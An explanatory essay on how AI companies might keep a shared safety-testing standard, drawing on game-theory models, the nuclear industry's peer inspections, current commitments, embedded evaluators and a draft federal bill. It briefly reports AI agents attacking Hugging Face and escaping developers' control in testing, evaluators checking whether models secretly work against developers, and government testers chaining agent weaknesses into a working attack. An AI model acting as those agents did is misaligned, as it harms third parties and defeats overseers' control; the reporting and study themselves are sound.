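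It is hard to tell which game AI companies are in. Karnofsky thinks slowing down might be a good idea if the rest of the industry could be relied on to do the same, which fits the assurance game. But an executive can easily say that he would slow down if everyone else did, whether or not he would.

### What makes cooperation likelier

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, sets out five factors that help companies keep a common standard. One is trust, which is *r* in the game above, and the other four change the payoffs. In the assurance game, improving any one of those four by one point lowers the confidence a company needs from two thirds to one half.

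| Factor | Change in the game | What might cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Both keep the test: 4 becomes 5 | Customers pay more for models that have passed it |
| Low exposure | Keeping it alone: 0 becomes 1 | A government buys only from companies that keep it |
| Low advantage | Cutting it alone: 3 becomes 2 | A regulator fines companies that cut |
| Shared downside | Both cut the test: 2 becomes 1 | An accident anywhere would bring harsh rules for everyone |

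Drug companies also want to be first to market, yet they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulators, courts and customers penalize them for their failures. These pressures are weaker in AI, where customers can't easily judge how safe a model is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

Companies can follow a common standard and still compete on everything else. Competing repeatedly helps them keep to it, because a company that cuts its tests this year can expect its rivals to respond next year. But such responses can also make companies trust each other less and less, so it is sometimes better to forgive a lapse.

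Askell and colleagues admit that their game is too simple. Companies keep a standard to varying degrees, can't always tell whether others are keeping it, and may fall short of it without meaning to. A company whose testing shrinks from ten days to four through separate exceptions never decides to cheat, but its rivals may still conclude that it did and shorten their own tests.

### A race with a finishing line

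A race can weaken precautions even if every competitor fears a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. It then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

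Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each settles on

*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*),

or on complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. With *µ* and *e* both at 1, two teams have a 50 percent chance of disaster and five teams have an 80 percent chance. Halving the enmity lowers these figures to zero and 60 percent. A higher *µ* also makes disaster less likely, because skill then counts for more than cutting corners.

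Information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. With two teams, *µ* at 2 and *e* at 1, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both.

In the assurance game, by contrast, information helped, because the companies learned something different. A company is reassured to learn that a rival still tests for ten days, but not that the rival's next model is nearly as good as its own. An auditor who worked for several companies could confirm how long each one tests without telling them about each other's progress.

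The percentages aren't forecasts, because the model assumes that the first team to finish settles everything, whereas companies have released one AI system after another for years. Askell and colleagues point out that such a race may never end, and that late entrants sometimes do better than pioneers. The model is more useful for showing how a race to the bottom could happen gradually. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might each reduce safety a little, then a little more, in response to the others, until they reach the dangerous outcome.

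### When restraint sets an example

A company that keeps its test while others cut theirs may persuade them to stop cutting, or it may lose customers. Suppose it sees a 50 percent chance that its rival will keep the test. In the assurance game, cutting is then worth 2.5 points and keeping is worth 2. But if the rival sees the company keep its test, and this raises the chance to 70 percent, keeping is worth 2.8. In the prisoner's dilemma, cutting is worth 3.5, so keeping is better only if the company's example raises the chance above 87.5 percent.

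After Anthropic published the first safety framework, other companies followed its example. A framework took fairly little effort to write, everyone could see which companies had one, and those without one had to explain why.

Anthropic lost a customer over another kind of restraint. In early 2026 it refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Axios reported that the department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, and that hours later OpenAI announced its own deal to provide models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, though critics thought its agreement allowed a wide range of military uses. Anthropic's app then rose to the top of Apple's download charts, so the refusal may also have won it some customers.

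The ten-day test would be a poor example to set because outsiders can't see it. To reassure rivals, the reviewer's company would have to publish how long it tests and let someone check.

### How nuclear operators came to inspect one another

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, American nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experts to inspect each plant about every two years. The teams include people who run plants for other utilities, so they know where to look for problems. INPO grades each plant and keeps its reports confidential, but the chief executives hear one another's grades at an annual meeting. The industry's own insurer also considers the grades when setting premiums.

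Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because the utilities believed that another serious accident at any plant could close every plant. This is an extreme form of the shared downside that Askell and colleagues describe. Utilities also gained little by cutting corners, because most had regional monopolies and did not take customers from each other. The lack of competition also let them share what they learned.

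INPO also had the backing of a government agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could shut plants down. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that its management was at fault, and the company's top executives soon left.

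The chemical industry tried something similar without such support. Its Responsible Care programme began in the United States in 1988, and for years it had no outside inspectors and no serious penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members were reducing pollution more slowly than companies that hadn't joined. Askell and colleagues suggest that INPO did better partly because the regulator could monitor it and impose real sanctions.

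INPO had failures too. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel. INPO's reviewers and the government's inspectors had both missed the damage.

In at least one respect, a safety failure at one AI company is beginning to implicate the others. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, the company's spokesperson said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). But AI companies compete for the same customers, so they have more to gain from skimping on safety than nuclear utilities did and more to lose from letting a rival's experts inspect them. An AI version of the Institute of Nuclear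 Power Operations (INPO), through which utilities review one another's plants, would probably need inspectors who don't work for competitors, and a regulator with more power over the companies than any American agency now has.

### Who checks the present arrangements

| Arrangement | Who checks | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Nobody officially | Bad publicity |
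| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Members share information | No public penalty |
| White House accord (2026) | An outside auditor or evaluator | Bad publicity |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | The European Commission's AI Office | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) | The state attorney general | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
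| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A new state office and the attorney general | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to set limits on severe risk and not to develop or deploy any model they couldn't keep within those limits. Each company sets its own limits. Twenty companies had signed, but only thirteen organisations had published a framework by October 2025, so at least seven signatories were late, and they faced no consequences.

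The Frontier Model Forum helps its members share information about threats and weaknesses, and publishes advice on good practice. That can build trust, but the Forum doesn't inspect any company.

Six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). President Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Mint, *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*), which means no court will enforce it.

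The European code is also voluntary, but it sets out one way to meet compulsory duties under the AI Act. Meta refused to sign the code but still has to obey the Act. A company that follows the code's safety chapter gives the AI Office a report on each of its most capable models before selling it in Europe. It also brings in independent evaluators, unless it can't find qualified ones or its model is no riskier than a suitable earlier one. Unless the AI Office checks the earlier model carefully, the second exception could allow the same kind of chain of comparisons that let a faulty hip implant onto the market.

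The American state laws mostly hold companies to their own promises. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to follow their safety frameworks, publish any important change to them with reasons within 30 days, and report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It sets no minimum testing time, so a company that never promised one, or that openly rewrites its promise, can test for four days. New York's law is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI.

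Enforcing a law also requires people who can recognise a breach. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

His suit against OpenAI a year later rests on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisances. The state alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards, and cites more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI reported losing control of agents during testing. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times' *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. The state also wants the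 court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to give up profits, which would affect the company more. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and seeking cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment and spoke of giving evaluators "employee-like access".

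Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. It pays Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic accepts that standards for funding and access aren't settled, and is discussing trials with nonprofits that would cover their own costs.

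OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to examine the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

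The assessors have much less access than an employee does. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and if an employee contacts Apollo's team without OpenAI's prior approval, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantial conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give the company the final say over so much of what the investigators examine.

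Apollo did get some useful protections. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

The most important gap for the reviewer is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. An assessor could spend four months at OpenAI without learning that testing had shrunk from ten days to four. Transluce and OpenAI plan a follow-up study in early 2027 that would come closer to such a check, because it would include how test results affect release decisions.

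A clean report should reassure a rival more if the evaluators were likely to catch a breach. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 60 percent chance that OpenAI is keeping some standard. If evaluators would catch a breach 30 percent of the time, a clean report raises the rival's estimate to 68 percent, barely above the two thirds that the assurance game requires. If they would catch a breach 90 percent of the time, the estimate rises to 94 percent. So the dispute about Slack and approved employees matters to OpenAI's competitors as well as to the public.

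### Pachocki's common limits

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to agree on a limit that none of them will pass for now. In *An Alien Mind*, he wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Pachocki, 2026). He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety bars, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

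On 22 November he suggested how to define such a limit. Developers would commit not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone", according to Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with 'perplexity' as key safety metric*. Altman supported the idea.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower scores are better. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. A limit on perplexity would not change when a rival released a stronger model, unlike limits subject to the competitor clauses in some companies' frameworks.

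But perplexity depends on which text the model predicts and how the company divides it into pieces, so companies would need to use the same text and keep it out of their training data. Later training can also make a model far more capable without improving its predictions much, which may be why Pachocki also mentions "other measurements". Based on the race model, telling companies exactly how close their rivals are could also tempt them to cut corners if the limit didn't hold.

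The proposal doesn't yet specify where the first limit is or who would check it. One milestone Pachocki has in mind is a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's written reasoning, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Until someone can verify compliance with a limit, a company that respects it takes the risk that others don't.

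### Anthropic's draft of a federal law

In October 2026, Politico revealed that Anthropic was circulating a draft bill among lawmakers. Congress had not passed a federal law on AI safety at the time. The draft would require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and undergo periodic assessments by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. Companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

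To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Wiblin adds that an order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. The draft would also override state rules on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, which he says would undo most of the laws in California, Illinois and New York.

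Anthropic had reason to fear giving the government more power. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that the Trump administration had banned the company from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Wiblin accepts this but argues that a company that distrusts Washington should want states to keep their powers, or at least let their attorneys general go to the same court.

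Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" and praised its rules on auditors' access to information. But he thought it weaker in important ways than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would give the government much more power to write rules and halt dangerous models. thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, wasn't sure the draft would be safer than no law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that Congress should override state law only with a very strong federal standard. He promised to make it clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model.

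Most of this dispute is about emergencies, and shortening a test is never an emergency. No judge would find that a modest upgrade released after four days of testing put 50 people in imminent danger, even if it were the fifth such upgrade. The parts of the draft that could protect the ten-day test are the continuing audits and the published frameworks. The draft would also take power over both away from the states, so a weak federal version could leave the reviewer with less protection than she has in California.

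### The limits of competition law

If the reviewer's company agreed with its rivals that they would all wait ten days before each release, they might be breaking the law. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a weak defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court struck the rule down in 1978, holding that the society couldn't defend it by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

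Regulators can also use competition law against agreements that limit safety or quality. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A common minimum for testing is therefore easier to defend if every company can still do more and choose its own release dates. Pachocki's limits would be harder to defend as a private agreement, because companies would be promising one another not to build a better product.

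Marketplace's *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?* describes another proposal, which Jonas Schuett of GovAI made in 2023. Each developer could promise, in a contract with the same auditor, to pause if a model failed certain tests. Rivals would then make no direct promises to each other, but a court might still find that they had an agreement if they had arranged the contracts together. Schuett wanted governments to enforce such pauses eventually.

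Government rules would remove most of the legal doubt. American law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that would restrict competition, so executives who say competition law prevents them from coordinating can still lobby Congress together.

### What staff can contribute

Safety staff have information that legislators and standards bodies need. A reviewer could, for example, record the day of testing on which her team finds each serious flaw. If 12 of the last 40 had turned up after day four, that would be a much better argument for a ten-day testing minimum than her opinion. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a case that suggests why the extra time can matter. Government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent that at first seemed useless to an attacker. After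 more analysis, the testers combined the weaknesses with another technique, and the attack worked about half the time.

She could also suggest that her company and a rival test each other's models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI did this in 2025, each relaxing some safeguards so that the other could test properly. Each company learned something about the other's models without having to take the other's word for it.

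Inside her company, she can ask to have the ten days written into the published framework, where Senate Bill 53 would apply to them. She can also ask that embedded evaluators see the testing calendar, and ask which bills the company supports, since its lobbyists may be weakening a rule that its testers want. Wiblin urges Anthropic's staff to object to the draft bill and thinks the policy team would probably listen if the staff kept up the pressure.

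Whether working for a binding rule deserves more of her time than a dispute over one release depends on how much her work raises the chance that the rule is adopted. In the earlier example, refusing to approve a release gained 4 points, because it had a one in ten chance of preventing the exception. Suppose that losing the ten-day test would do 1,000 points of harm at each of five companies, and that a binding rule would preserve the test at all of them. Working for the rule is then worth more than the refusal if it raises the chance of adoption by more than 4 in 5,000, or 0.08 percentage points. A senior tester whom a regulator has asked for evidence could easily raise it by that much, but someone who adds a signature to a letter that already has a thousand probably couldn't.

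If rivals have already cut their tests, the industry's rules deserve more of her attention, because her managers will ask for four days before every launch and she will face the same argument again even if she wins this one. If her company is the first to consider cutting, the dispute over the release matters more, because other companies could use its exception to justify their own cuts.

Safety staff also can't wait for a law before dealing with a dangerous release. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but it takes effect more than a year later. In the meantime, a reviewer who records each exception, and the results of any skipped tests that are run later, is collecting evidence that lawmakers will need for the next law.
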